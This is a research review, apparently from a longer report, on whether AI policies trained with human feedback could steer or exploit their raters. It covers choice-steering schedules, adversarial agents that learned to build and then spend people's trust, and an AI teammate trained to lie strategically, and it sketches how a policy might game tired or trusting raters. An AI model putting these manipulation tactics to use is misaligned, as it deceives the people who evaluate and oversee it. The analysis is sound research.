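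The same paper draws on the hot stove effect, named after the cat that sits on a hot stove and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. People who have a bad experience with an option stop choosing it, so they never find out that it has improved. Entrants in the competition could use this effect to keep players from collecting the 25 rewards they had to place on the other option, because players who gave up on that option early would miss most of its later rewards.

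CATIE's target share was probably about 65%. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues compared the top static schedule with two versions of their dynamic program, which scored 70.4% and 69.2%. The static schedule trailed the first by 3 to 8 percentage points and the second by 2 to 7, and the midpoint of each range puts it close to 65%. This estimate assumes that the top static schedule was CATIE's, an inference from the organisers' account of which schedule did best.

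CATIE's lead over intuitive schedules was narrower than the press release suggests. *Behind RaCaS*, by one of the program's designers, describes a static schedule that the team built without a model. They placed the target's rewards early and left many of the other option's rewards until late. They also put some of the other option's rewards straight after a target reward, reasoning that people rarely switch right after a win. The schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the static winner's result, although CATIE may well have beaten the intuitive schedules as a group.

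### How RaCaS works

The same team's dynamic program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), got the highest target share in the competition. The team got the idea from watching colleagues try the static schedules. The colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, and they seemed to enjoy it. The designers guessed that people would stay with an option whose rewards they could predict, even if its rewards were no better than the other option's.

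RaCaS starts by paying on every second consecutive choice of the target, then gradually widens the gap between rewards and later narrows it again.

| Trials | The target pays on | Share of target choices that pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | every second choice | 50% |
| 12–25 | every third | 33% |
| 26–40 | every fourth | 25% |
| 41–60 | every fifth | 20% |
| 61–80 | every fourth | 25% |
| 81–100 | every third | 33% |

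These rates apply to a player who stays with the target. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops and restarts only after the player has returned to the target for a while. After ten choices in a row without a reward, RaCaS switches to an easier version of the pattern.

The threat of losing the pattern matters because players can exploit a predictable schedule. A player who knows that the target gives a reward only on every fourth choice could choose the other option on the three unrewarded trials without losing anything. Under RaCaS, switching breaks the sequence, and the player doesn't get the reward that was due.

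RaCaS also has to place 25 rewards on the other option. It places none there at first. Later, when a player seems committed to the target, it puts a reward on both options in the same trial. Suppose a player has made three unrewarded choices in a row and expects the fourth to be rewarded. The player picks the target and gets a reward, without seeing that the other option had one too. This uses up one of the 25 rewards without giving the player a reason to switch. RaCaS saves any that remain for the last trials.

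A player who tries the other option partway through will usually find no reward, and so has less reason to try it again. On average, about three-quarters of the rewards that players found came from the target. Judging by what they had seen, players were also right that the target gave more rewards per choice, but what they had seen was a misleading sample.

### What RaCaS achieved

The 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time on average, more than twice as often as the other option. The two versions of the program differed only slightly, and their results were close enough to count as a replication within the competition. The average was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split (Cohen's d), which implies that individual shares typically varied by about 17 percentage points around the average, and some players hardly favoured the target at all.

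Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented), which found an average effect of only d = 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. The comparison favors RaCaS, though, because it controlled every outcome a player saw for 100 trials, while many nudges are one-off changes in a busy setting, such as a new default on a form.

Players earned about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who picked the target between 40% and 60% of the time collected 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. On the other schedules, the first group collected 30.6 and everyone else 28.6.

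Players earned less partly because they gave up money to stay with a pattern, as Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude, and partly because the schedule itself lowered what anyone could earn. When both options hold a reward on the same trial, a player can collect only one, so choosing the target then costs nothing. Most of the loss from being steered came at the end, when RaCaS had to place its leftover rewards on the other option and players who were still exploring found them. Being steered cost a typical player three or four cents.

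### Which entry won

Both papers appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, and they seem to contradict each other. One concludes that a model-based approach was most successful, while the other reports that a program without a fitted model beat every other entry.

Most likely, they cover different tracks. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint on the competition as an account of the static track. The rules also allowed the organisers to invite the winners to co-author the summary paper. Plonsky, who helped design CATIE, is one of the preprint's three authors, and neither of RaCaS's designers is. So CATIE was probably the best of the schedules fixed in advance, and RaCaS was the best overall.

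RaCaS scored about 5 points higher than the CATIE schedule, the best static one, but RaCaS was in the dynamic track and could react to each player. In the organisers' simulations, being able to react added 6 points for an engineer with the right model. That advantage could explain the whole gap, so the result doesn't show that intuition beats modelling.

### Whether steering needs a quantitative model

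The case for models is strongest when the schedule can't react to the player's choices, because an engineer can test millions of static schedules on a simulated player before any person sees one, while an architect has only a few rules of thumb for choosing between them. Dan and Loewenstein also wanted to use steering as a new test of the models. Psychologists usually compare models by how well they fit existing choices, but they disagree about how much to penalise complicated ones. A contest avoids that dispute by comparing how much each model's schedule shifts people's choices.

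On that test, CATIE beat Q-learning, which suggests that people remember more than a running score for each option. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of evidence for this by building neural networks into models of reward learning to see which parts the models needed. The successful models had flexible memories that kept a rich record of past events, and the researchers concluded that their results cast doubt on all models that only update a single expected reward.

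However, the test is imperfect because a schedule's score depends on both the model and the search used to find the schedule. Nobody can search all 10⁴⁶ possible schedules, so a worse model could win if it was paired with a better search.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues disagree, pointing out that RaCaS used a simple idea about what people like and that its designers chose many of its details more or less arbitrarily. The designers tried it on colleagues and adjusted it, but they didn't fit a model of choice. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also argue that current reinforcement-learning models can't explain why structure seemed to matter more to players than expected value.

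Their results don't establish that last point. RaCaS gave players a pattern, but it also rewarded half of their early target choices while never rewarding the other option. An ordinary Q-learner would come to prefer the target under those conditions too, and habit could then help keep players choosing it. To isolate the pattern's effect, an experiment would need a second group whose target gave rewards at the same rates but at unpredictable times. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty.

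The two camps are also less distinct than their names suggest, because CATIE is a collection of qualitative observations about people with numbers attached, and RaCaS has precise thresholds. The best test of a model's value would compare RaCaS with a dynamic schedule optimised for CATIE, so that both could react to the player.

RaCaS succeeded without a fitted model. This result matters most for the question of exploiting raters, because a policy would have to find what works by trial and error. The designers of RaCaS also used some trial and error, but they knew what they were looking for and could watch the effect of each change over a whole session.

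### How far the result carries over to raters

The players were online workers doing a dull task for a fixed fee of 40 cents plus a cent for each reward. Some probably clicked without thinking. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues repeated the analysis without people who pressed the same button more than 95% of the time, and the result did not change significantly.

The tiny stakes are harder to dismiss, because a player who suspected that the other option was worth another look could gain only a few cents by checking. Larger rewards might make people more careful, but a related experiment gives some reason to doubt it. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) reports on people who played 100 rounds of a bandit task in which one option was better than the other. They returned to the worse option more often than they should have, even when the stakes were higher. Nobody was trying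 to steer these players, so the experiment shows only that higher stakes don't reliably fix people's mistakes in this kind of task.

RaCaS's influence on players grew through most of the 100 trials, but each player took part in only one session, so the results can't show whether the effect would last overnight or into a second session. The rules also forced RaCaS to deliver its leftover rewards at the end, just before the player left. A user who returns to an assistant every day, by contrast, has time to notice that the alternative has improved.

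The players knew that their job was to collect rewards, but they also had no reason to suspect that an algorithm was placing those rewards to influence them. A warning might have made them check the other option more often. Paid raters look for bad answers, which should give them some protection, but they don't usually expect the sequence of answers to influence them either.

RaCaS also had the advantage of controlling both options, so it could make the alternative look bad just when a player was likely to try it. A policy has similar control when a rater compares two of the policy's answers, but an assistant can't make a competitor's product fail on the day a user tries it. RaCaS's task was harder in one respect, because it had to assign the same number of rewards to both options. An AI model has no such constraint and can put all its best answers wherever they will raise its ratings most.

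## An AI adversary trained on a model of human learners

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an AI agent, which they call the adversary, to find its own ways of steering people, whereas RaCaS began with its designers' guess about what people like. The adversary practised on a neural network that imitated human choices, then played against new people. The researchers tried this in three tasks: the competition's two-armed bandit, a test of self-control, and a game about trust.

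The adversary was more like a policy in training, because nobody gave it a theory of persuasion. It earned points when players did what the researchers had chosen as its goal, and it learned by trial and error how to earn more.

### How the method works

The bandit adversary needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, so training it directly on people would have taken far too long and been expensive. The researchers therefore built a model of human learners to train it on instead.

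They started with records of people doing the task without an adversary, and fitted a recurrent network to those people's choices, as in Dezfouli's earlier study of depression and bipolar disorder. Between trials the network keeps a short list of numbers (ten for the bandit task), called its internal state, which summarises the player's history. The internal state is roughly equivalent to the rater state, since it holds the information from earlier trials that the network uses to predict the next choice.

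The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary against it. Before each bandit trial, the adversary receives the network's internal state, the trial number and a count of the rewards used so far. It decides whether to put a reward on the target option, the other option, both or neither, and it earns a point whenever the simulated player picks the target. The training algorithm, deep Q-learning, estimates how many points each of these four moves will eventually bring. Leaving aside any discount for later points, the estimate for a move should equal

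points earned now + the best estimate available on the next trial.

This rule lets an early reward get credit for much later choices. Suppose a reward on trial 5 makes the player more likely to pick the target through trial 15. The better prospects on trial 15 then raise the estimates for trial 14, which raise those for trial 13, and so on back to trial 5.

Finally, the adversary plays against new people. The network's only role now is to update its internal state after each of the person's real choices, and the adversary uses that state to place the next reward.

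An adversary that receives this running summary of each player is called closed-loop. An open-loop adversary receives no information about the player's actions, so it has to find a sequence that works well on average. The difference is much like the one between the competition's dynamic and static tracks.

The bandit adversary also had to follow the competition's rule of assigning exactly 25 rewards to each option. The program running the task enforced this by giving an option no more rewards after its 25th and, if an option had ten rewards left with ten trials to go, by assigning it a reward on each of those trials.

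### Steering choices in the bandit task

The researchers first tried the method on 1,000 simulated Q-learners with the same parameters that Dan and Loewenstein had used. The adversary got these Q-learners to pick the target on 73.4% of trials, and the network that imitated them on 73.8%. Dan and Loewenstein had reached 70% with a dynamic schedule built from the Q-learning equations. The new adversary did at least as well using only a record of choices.

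Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network for the human version to the choices of 484 people from Dan and Loewenstein's published data. The adversary then played 157 new people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who picked the target on 70% of trials, compared with 50% for an even split. The adversary did better against the network, with a target share of 76.4%. RaCaS later reached 69.8% with people in the same task without a fitted model.

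The researchers examined simulated games to see how the adversary steered players toward the target. In one game, it rewarded the target on consecutive trials at the start, until the player had settled on it. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the player there and saved rewards for later. It placed the other option's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to choose that option. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

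The timing also depended on the player's habits. One simulated player tended to try the other option, find nothing and go straight back to the target. Each time, the adversary put a reward on the other option just after the player had left it.

RaCaS used several of the same tactics, including generous early rewards for the target and hidden rewards on the other option. Because the two programs came from very different methods, this overlap is some evidence that the tactics exploit a real feature of how people learn. But the programs also had the same budget, which may explain part of the overlap, since any program that has to give 25 rewards to the other option will try to hide them.

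### Timing mistakes in the go/no-go task

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for a "go" shape, such as an orange circle, and not press it for a "no-go" shape, such as a blue triangle. One shape in ten was a no-go. The adversary couldn't change that proportion, but it chose where in the sequence the no-go shapes appeared, and its goal was to cause as many errors as possible.

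This adversary was open-loop. The researchers fitted the network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary's order on 139 others. They averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. The difference was statistically reliable but small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies only to people who were paying reasonable attention.

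The adversary put more of the no-go shapes towards the end. People in the random-order data had made more mistakes on no-go shapes as the task went on, so moving those shapes later was an obvious way to cause more mistakes. It couldn't put them all at the end, though, because people would then only need to stay alert for a short time.

Most of this effect probably came from a change that was happening anyway. The adversary only had to time the difficult items to coincide with the lapses. A policy might benefit in the same way from a rater who gets tired late in a session.

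### Building trust and then spending it

The third task most resembles the example of the rater who stops checking references. An investor gets 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can give any of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee, repaying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of what it received.

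The researchers fitted the network to 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible for itself and one to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

The self-interested adversary repaid generously in the early rounds, although nobody had programmed it to build trust first. It then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. When an investor put in very little at the start, the adversary repaid as much as 75% to encourage larger investments.

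Repaying the investor can raise the trustee's total earnings. If the investor puts in 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and repaying 75% costs 22.5. But if the repayment persuades the investor to put in 20 next time, the trustee receives 60 instead of 30, which more than covers the cost. Any repayment lowers the trustee's earnings in the current round, so an adversary trained only on that round would never repay anything. The adversary learned to repay generously because its training counted earnings from all ten rounds.

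Against 209 people, this adversary earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair adversary. The random trustee is fairly easy to beat, because on average it gives back half of what it receives. The experiment didn't include a simple rule such as "repay a quarter every time", which might have beaten the random trustee too.

The fair adversary played 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. If someone invested 10 units, it returned roughly 30% of the tripled amount, which left both players with about 20. It couldn't equalise earnings when someone invested fewer than 5, because the investor had kept more than 15 and the trustee had received less than 15. It therefore repaid small investors generously in the early rounds to encourage larger investments. The self-interested adversary did much the same, so an investor would have had trouble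 telling the two apart in those rounds.

### What happened when the learner was the wrong one

Dezfouli and colleagues also swapped the two bandit adversaries, so that each played against the kind of learner it hadn't trained on.

| Adversary trained on | Target share against the network fitted to Q-learners | Target share against the network fitted to people |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
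| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Both adversaries lost most of their lead over an even split. The one trained on Q-learners kept about a third of it, and the one trained on people kept about a fifth.

Their tactics help to explain this. Against Q-learners, the adversary gave the target only a few rewards in the first half and the other option none, which was enough to keep the chance of a target choice at around 70% to 80%. It used up the other option's rewards near the end, while rewarding the target more often to cancel out their effect. Against the network fitted to people, it gave more rewards at the start and reacted more to what the player had just done. A swapped adversary presumably also misjudged its opponent, because it tracked choices using a network fitted to a different kind of learner.

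Like Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the result suggests that an adversary needs a good model of the particular learner it faces. Reacting to every choice helps little if the adversary misjudges what the choices mean.

This result has two limitations. Dezfouli and colleagues ran the swaps only in simulation, testing the adversary trained on Q-learners against the network fitted to people but never against people. The Q-learners also all had the same fixed parameters. An adversary trained on Q-learners with parameters fitted to real players might have done better, so the result doesn't show that every simple equation is a poor model of how people learn.

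The adversary trained on people also worked on 157 people who were not among the 484 in the data, without any prior data on them. Its target share was only about six points below its simulated result. This suggests that a tactic learned on one group of annotators could work on another group doing the same job, while a tactic learned on a poor simulation of annotators might fail on real ones.

### Situations the network had never seen

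An adversary searches for the sequence that gets the simulated player to choose the target most often. That search can lead far from the ordinary play the network learned from, and the adversary may then be exploiting mistakes in the network that people don't share. Dezfouli and colleagues raise this problem themselves, calling it "extrapolation error".

In RLHF, the penalty for moving far from the starting policy guards against a similar problem. Dezfouli and colleagues instead kept their networks small, reasoning that a small network has less capacity to learn peculiarities of its data.

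The drop from 76.4% against the network to 70% against people may reflect this error. The researchers suggest it could also have occurred because the people they tested differed from the people whose choices they had used for training. With Q-learners, the adversary did almost equally well against the network and the actual learners. So the method doesn't always overestimate the adversary's success, although a Q-learner is much easier to imitate than a person.

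When an adversary fails on people, the researchers propose recording people's responses to it, refitting the network to them, training a new adversary and repeating the cycle. They expect this process will often converge but didn't test it. Iterated RLHF has much the same structure. In both cases, the new data correct the model's errors and also record how people behave after exposure to the system.

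### An AI teammate that chooses when to lie

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, applied the approach in a setting closer to real use of AI. They put 75 university students into 25 teams of three to answer 25 trivia questions with an AI teammate. In each round, the students saw the AI's answer, discussed the question, and divided influence points among themselves and the AI. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, so the students had an incentive to learn whom to trust.

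The AI answered with 75% accuracy for the first ten rounds. In the other fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score, deciding each time whether to lie or tell the truth. When it lied, if the player who had been most accurate so far was wrong, it backed that player's answer. It planned ahead using a model of how the team's trust would change, because a lie does more damage when people still trust the liar. For 13 teams the model was a neural network, and for 12 it was a simpler psychological model that counted each player's past successes and failures.

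Scores fell significantly under the neural-network attacker (p < 0.01) but not under the psychological one (p = 0.12), and the difference between the two was also significant (p < 0.05). A better model of people again seems to have given better control over them, though it may not explain the whole difference, because the two attackers also had different reward functions and planned over different periods. The later conference version of *Learning to Lie* adds that the psychological model predicted whom people would trust nearly as well as the neural network did.

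The experiment also lacked a group whose AI gave wrong answers just as often but at random. More wrong answers will usually hurt a team that listens to the AI, whether or not they are planned, so it's unclear how much of the damage came from the AI managing the students' trust. The students did learn to distrust the AI as its errors mounted, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent the harm.

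Even so, the AI teammate in this study lacked one of the bandit adversary's most unrealistic powers, control over the players' rewards. It could only choose its own answers, as a chatbot does. However, the students found out the truth after every round, which many raters never do.

### Who is easiest to steer, and whether anyone could tell

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied how adversarial schedules affect players in the bandit and go/no-go tasks. They replaced the larger networks with ones small enough to analyse, with only four internal units, and calculated where a player's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. For one bandit option that repeatedly gave no reward, the preference would settle at −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under the adversary. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing that option, the chance of choosing it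 rose from 44% to 75%, which means players would have stuck with an option that had stopped giving rewards.

They also report that a player's resting point before the manipulation predicted how susceptible the player was (r = −0.60), and that 36% of players were resistant. Based on this, they propose an audit in which a company or regulator would fit a tiny network to each user's behaviour and check whether the resting point had moved outside its natural range.

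The idea is attractive because it needs only logs of behaviour, but its prediction of who is susceptible should be interpreted carefully. If susceptibility means the change from a player's starting point, it can correlate negatively with that starting point through arithmetic alone. People who start low have more room to rise, and if the starting and later measurements were unrelated, the slope of the change against the starting point would be −1. The reported slope is −0.86. A convincing test would predict which new players will resist before exposing them to the adversary.

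### Language models in place of people

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, repeated the bandit and trust experiments with language models as the players. Each prompt described the game as a choice between two planets with hidden gold and listed what had happened on earlier trials. The models' weights never changed, so any learning came from the history in the prompt. For each model, the researchers fitted a recurrent network to its choices and trained an adversary against that network.

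| Player | Target share without an adversary | Target share with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the original study | About 50% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the four models were much easier to steer than people. After an early reward drew them to an option, they rarely left it, so the adversary could use up the other option's rewards almost unnoticed. The fourth, GPT-3.5, kept exploring and started to switch when the target option's rewards ran out.

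The learners ranked very differently in the trust game. The self-interested adversary earned 273 units on average from people and 377 from GPT-3.5, which kept investing despite poor repayments. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so cautiously that they ended up with more than the adversary. A learner that is hard to exploit in one task can evidently be easy to exploit in another, so a good result on a single test is weak evidence that a rater would be safe from exploitation.

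Somewhat newer models also tended to repeat one choice in the bandit task. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model through 200 games per condition. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time and the models ran at their least random setting, each model chose the same planet on at least 80% of trials in at least nine games out of ten. People in the same task split their choices almost evenly on average.

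Wang and colleagues fitted the usual learning equations and found low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22, and values of β close to the maximum the fit allowed. Small early differences therefore became fixed choices. The fit had no term for habit, which the researchers acknowledge may have distorted the result. The same problem arose in the human studies.

These differences matter when language models are used as simulated raters. A policy that learned to steer such a simulator might learn tactics that suit a stubborn player, and the results from swapping the adversaries suggest that these tactics could work badly on people. Likewise, if an AI model supplies the ratings, evidence that people resist a tactic does not show that the AI will resist it.

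### How the adversary's position differs from a policy's in RLHF

The researchers gave the adversary an explicit goal of changing what people did. Developers who use RLHF don't set that goal, but the rewards are similar. The bandit adversary earned a point when a player picked the target, and a policy earns a high score when a rater would probably pick its answer. The more important difference is that a policy can also earn a high score by giving a better answer. The bandit adversary had no equivalent option, because the target was never better than the alternative.

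The adversary also controlled people's rewards by deciding whether each player saw a smiley face or a sad one, and the player had no other evidence about the options. A policy writes the answers that a rater reads, so it influences what the rater learns about the policy. But its answers have to respond to the prompt, and the rater can often check them independently. The trivia experiment suggests that such checks limit the damage without preventing it.

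Training also rewarded the adversary for its influence over the whole game, which made early generosity worthwhile in the trust game. Standard RLHF, by contrast, scores each answer separately.

The adversary also had a simulator of the human, on which it could test sequences thousands of times before it was used on real people. The nearest equivalent in RLHF is the reward model, but an ordinary reward model doesn't account for the rater's state, so a policy can't learn from it how to win a rater's trust. A developer could remove this protection unintentionally, for example by giving the reward model a user's earlier conversations so that it predicts their ratings more accurately. The policy would then be training against something much closer to Dezfouli's network, although it would still need an incentive to raise later ratings.

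## How much raters' judgements drift

The steering experiments show that controlling what people see can change what they choose. Raters' judgements of AI outputs also change for reasons unrelated to the outputs, and most records of drift don't show what caused it.

Suppose a rater scores an answer four out of five on Monday, then sees it again on Friday, doesn't recognise it, and scores it three. Researchers tend to call any such change drift, but it could have several causes.

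### Four reasons for a changed rating

A rater may score the same answer lower on Friday than on Monday for several reasons. The rater may have no firm opinion, in which case the change is random and the score could just as easily have gone up. The rater may have been tired by Friday and marked everything lower, or may have learned the guidelines since Monday, so that the lower score is the correct one. The answers seen in between may also have raised the rater's standards. After four days of excellent answers, Monday's might look ordinary, much as a teacher may expect more from a pupil who is improving.

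A policy can exploit a rater's learning only when its own outputs cause the change in the rater's judgements. It can still benefit from tiredness, as the go/no-go adversary did when it put the difficult shapes late in the task. The causes of drift can also overlap. If long answers tire raters, the policy is partly causing their fatigue.

Asking for a second rating of the same answer is the basic way to study all four.

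| Cause | How repeated ratings change | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | Up and down about equally | The changes cancel over many repeats |
| Time or fatigue | With the hours or days worked | It appears whatever outputs the rater has seen |
| Learning the guidelines | Towards the written standard | Raters agree more with experts |
| The outputs being rated | Depends on what the rater saw | Raters who see different outputs, assigned at random, change differently |

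### Repeated ratings in two AI datasets

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searches two public datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, people score language models' replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The paper counts a pair of scores as inconsistent if the same person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart.

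Some raters gave the same reply very different scores. One PRISM annotator scored a model's stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same accurate answer about burying a geocache at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which one person had rated the same reply from the same model twice. They concluded that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and formed an opinion on the spot in another 14. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

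The average gap of 35 points means little, because the researchers picked only cases with gaps of at least 15. The 44 cases show how far people can reverse themselves, but not how often they do. Three of the cases may come from the greeting alone, since its three ratings make three pairs.

The 44 came from a set of 136 inconsistent pairs. In about half of the 136, the prompts matched but the model's replies differed, so the annotator may have been right to score them differently. The overall rates don't help much in measuring drift either. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 20% of similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (136 of 683), but in a robustness check in the same paper the rate was 55% of about 44,000 pairs. Both sets probably include many different replies to the same prompt.

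PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it includes three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across all annotators, the two versions averaged 80 and 65.

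That is a large effect, although a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. But it is a fixed bias rather than drift, because if a milder wording lowers people's sense of danger, it does so the first time they see it.

### What changes without the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100.

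"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here because PluriHarms has no repeated items. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

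But prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 40 to a story about children teasing a cat and 90 to a graphic story about torturing one will have a higher ratio than someone who gives both 90. The first person may be reading more carefully.

The half of the group with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half moves the average by only about 6.6 points.

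The flipped verdicts come from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, these together make up 18.6% of it, and dropping the inconsistent annotators alone would flip the verdict on about 11%.

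Even the smaller numbers matter to a developer, because the choice of annotators still decides the label on a fair number of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found no easy way to screen annotators in advance, since age, politics, education and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

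We can learn very little from this result about whether policies exploit raters, though, because it compares different people and doesn't follow anyone over time. The annotators were also scoring prompts, so no policy output could have changed their judgements.

### Two annotators and a thousand sentences

The causes of drift are hard to separate, even in a study designed to measure it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the phrase "rather than" annoys readers. The phrase has become about seven times as common in computational linguistics papers since 2019. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate, unsure or garbled, without knowing which paper each came from. Eighty of the early items reappeared later in disguised form.

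The first annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80 items, and the second did so on 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like random inconsistency. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few changes to draw a conclusion from.

The second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Within each batch the rate was flat. They may have been in a worse mood on the second day, or labelling the first batch may have taught them to notice more. The difference could also be due to chance, since the rise over the whole job was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). It was the other annotator who reported noticing more as the work went on, though their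 rate barely changed (11.5% and 11.6%).

The second batch also had a larger share of sentences from 2026. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 sentences in it as a precaution, citing 2018 research on how a category's share of a sample can affect how readily people apply it.

A policy could use this effect because its outputs determine the mix of answers that raters see. If the share of overconfident answers affects what raters count as overconfident, a policy that produces more of them changes the standard raters will apply to it.

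### Exam markers over days and years

Exam marking offers better evidence about how judgements change over time, because researchers have long tracked such changes in markers. They call a marker's tendency to give low marks "severity". In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) had ten people mark the same 134 student essays over four days, a quarter of them each day. Each marker got the essays in a different random order, so a marker couldn't appear to get harsher just because the weak essays came last.

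Uto's model places students and markers on the same scale. Apart from each marker's habits in using the five marks, the probability of a given mark depends only on

student's ability − marker's severity that day.

Ability has a standard deviation of 1, so if a marker's severity falls by 0.5, essays get the marks they would have got if every student had been half a standard deviation better.

| Marker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
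|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker 9, the steadiest | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Marker 6 | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Marker 4, the least steady | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Average of all ten | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.31 |

Eight of the ten markers stayed within a range of 0.20 over the four days, but Marker 4 ranged over 0.58. On the second day, Marker 4 gave an average student's essay the same marks that an essay by a student at about the 72nd percentile would have got on the fourth.

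The differences between markers were larger still. On the first day, the harshest and the most lenient were 1.38 apart. And the average of all ten hardly moved, because some markers became stricter while others became more lenient. (Uto's model assumes that a marker's severity each day is close to the previous day's, so it may smooth out some real changes.)

Over longer periods, the effect on students' results also seems to be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes how marking changed from one round of a testing programme to the next. Maths marking was stable. In English, markers became slightly more severe on short answers and some essay traits, and moderately more lenient on other essay traits. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales that span 432 to 582 points.

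The company makes money by scoring exams, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion. Each student's result also combines marks on many answers, which can hide large changes in how individual markers score.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay markers through five periods while supervisors passed on feedback about how severely they were marking. The markers drifted towards the average. That looks more like learning a shared standard than getting tired, although some may just have started avoiding extreme marks.

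Exam marking is only a rough guide to AI feedback. Exam markers usually have a detailed marking guide and supervisors who check their work. More importantly, exam essays aren't written by a system trained to please the particular marker, so these markers' drift was not caused by an author learning from their marks.

### When many raters shift together

In Uto's experiment, a developer who averaged the ten markers' scores would have seen almost no drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry instead that raters who share a vendor, a schedule and distressing material will all shift in the same direction.

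Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters might still be strained from labelling violent content for an earlier safety project when they compare chatbot answers, or that the comparisons themselves might strain them by including prompts about abuse or self-harm. In either case, they expect strained raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, and to do so more as their exposure adds up.

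The hypothesis is untested. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. There is no evidence that strain changes which answers they pick.

Suppose raters make a fraction f of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The share of votes for that answer then rises by f × δ. If a fifth of the judgements are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points, and hiring more raters doesn't reduce that rise.

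The other problem is overconfidence. When raters in the same group tend to err together, each extra rater adds less information. For groups of n raters whose judgements have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ.

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

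A shared shift is also hard to notice. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. If the same strained raters made those comparisons, a reward model that has learned their bias will score well on the test.

The same arithmetic would apply if the policy caused the change in raters' judgements. Raters are especially likely to share such a change, because they all read the same model's answers.

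### What a comparison cancels

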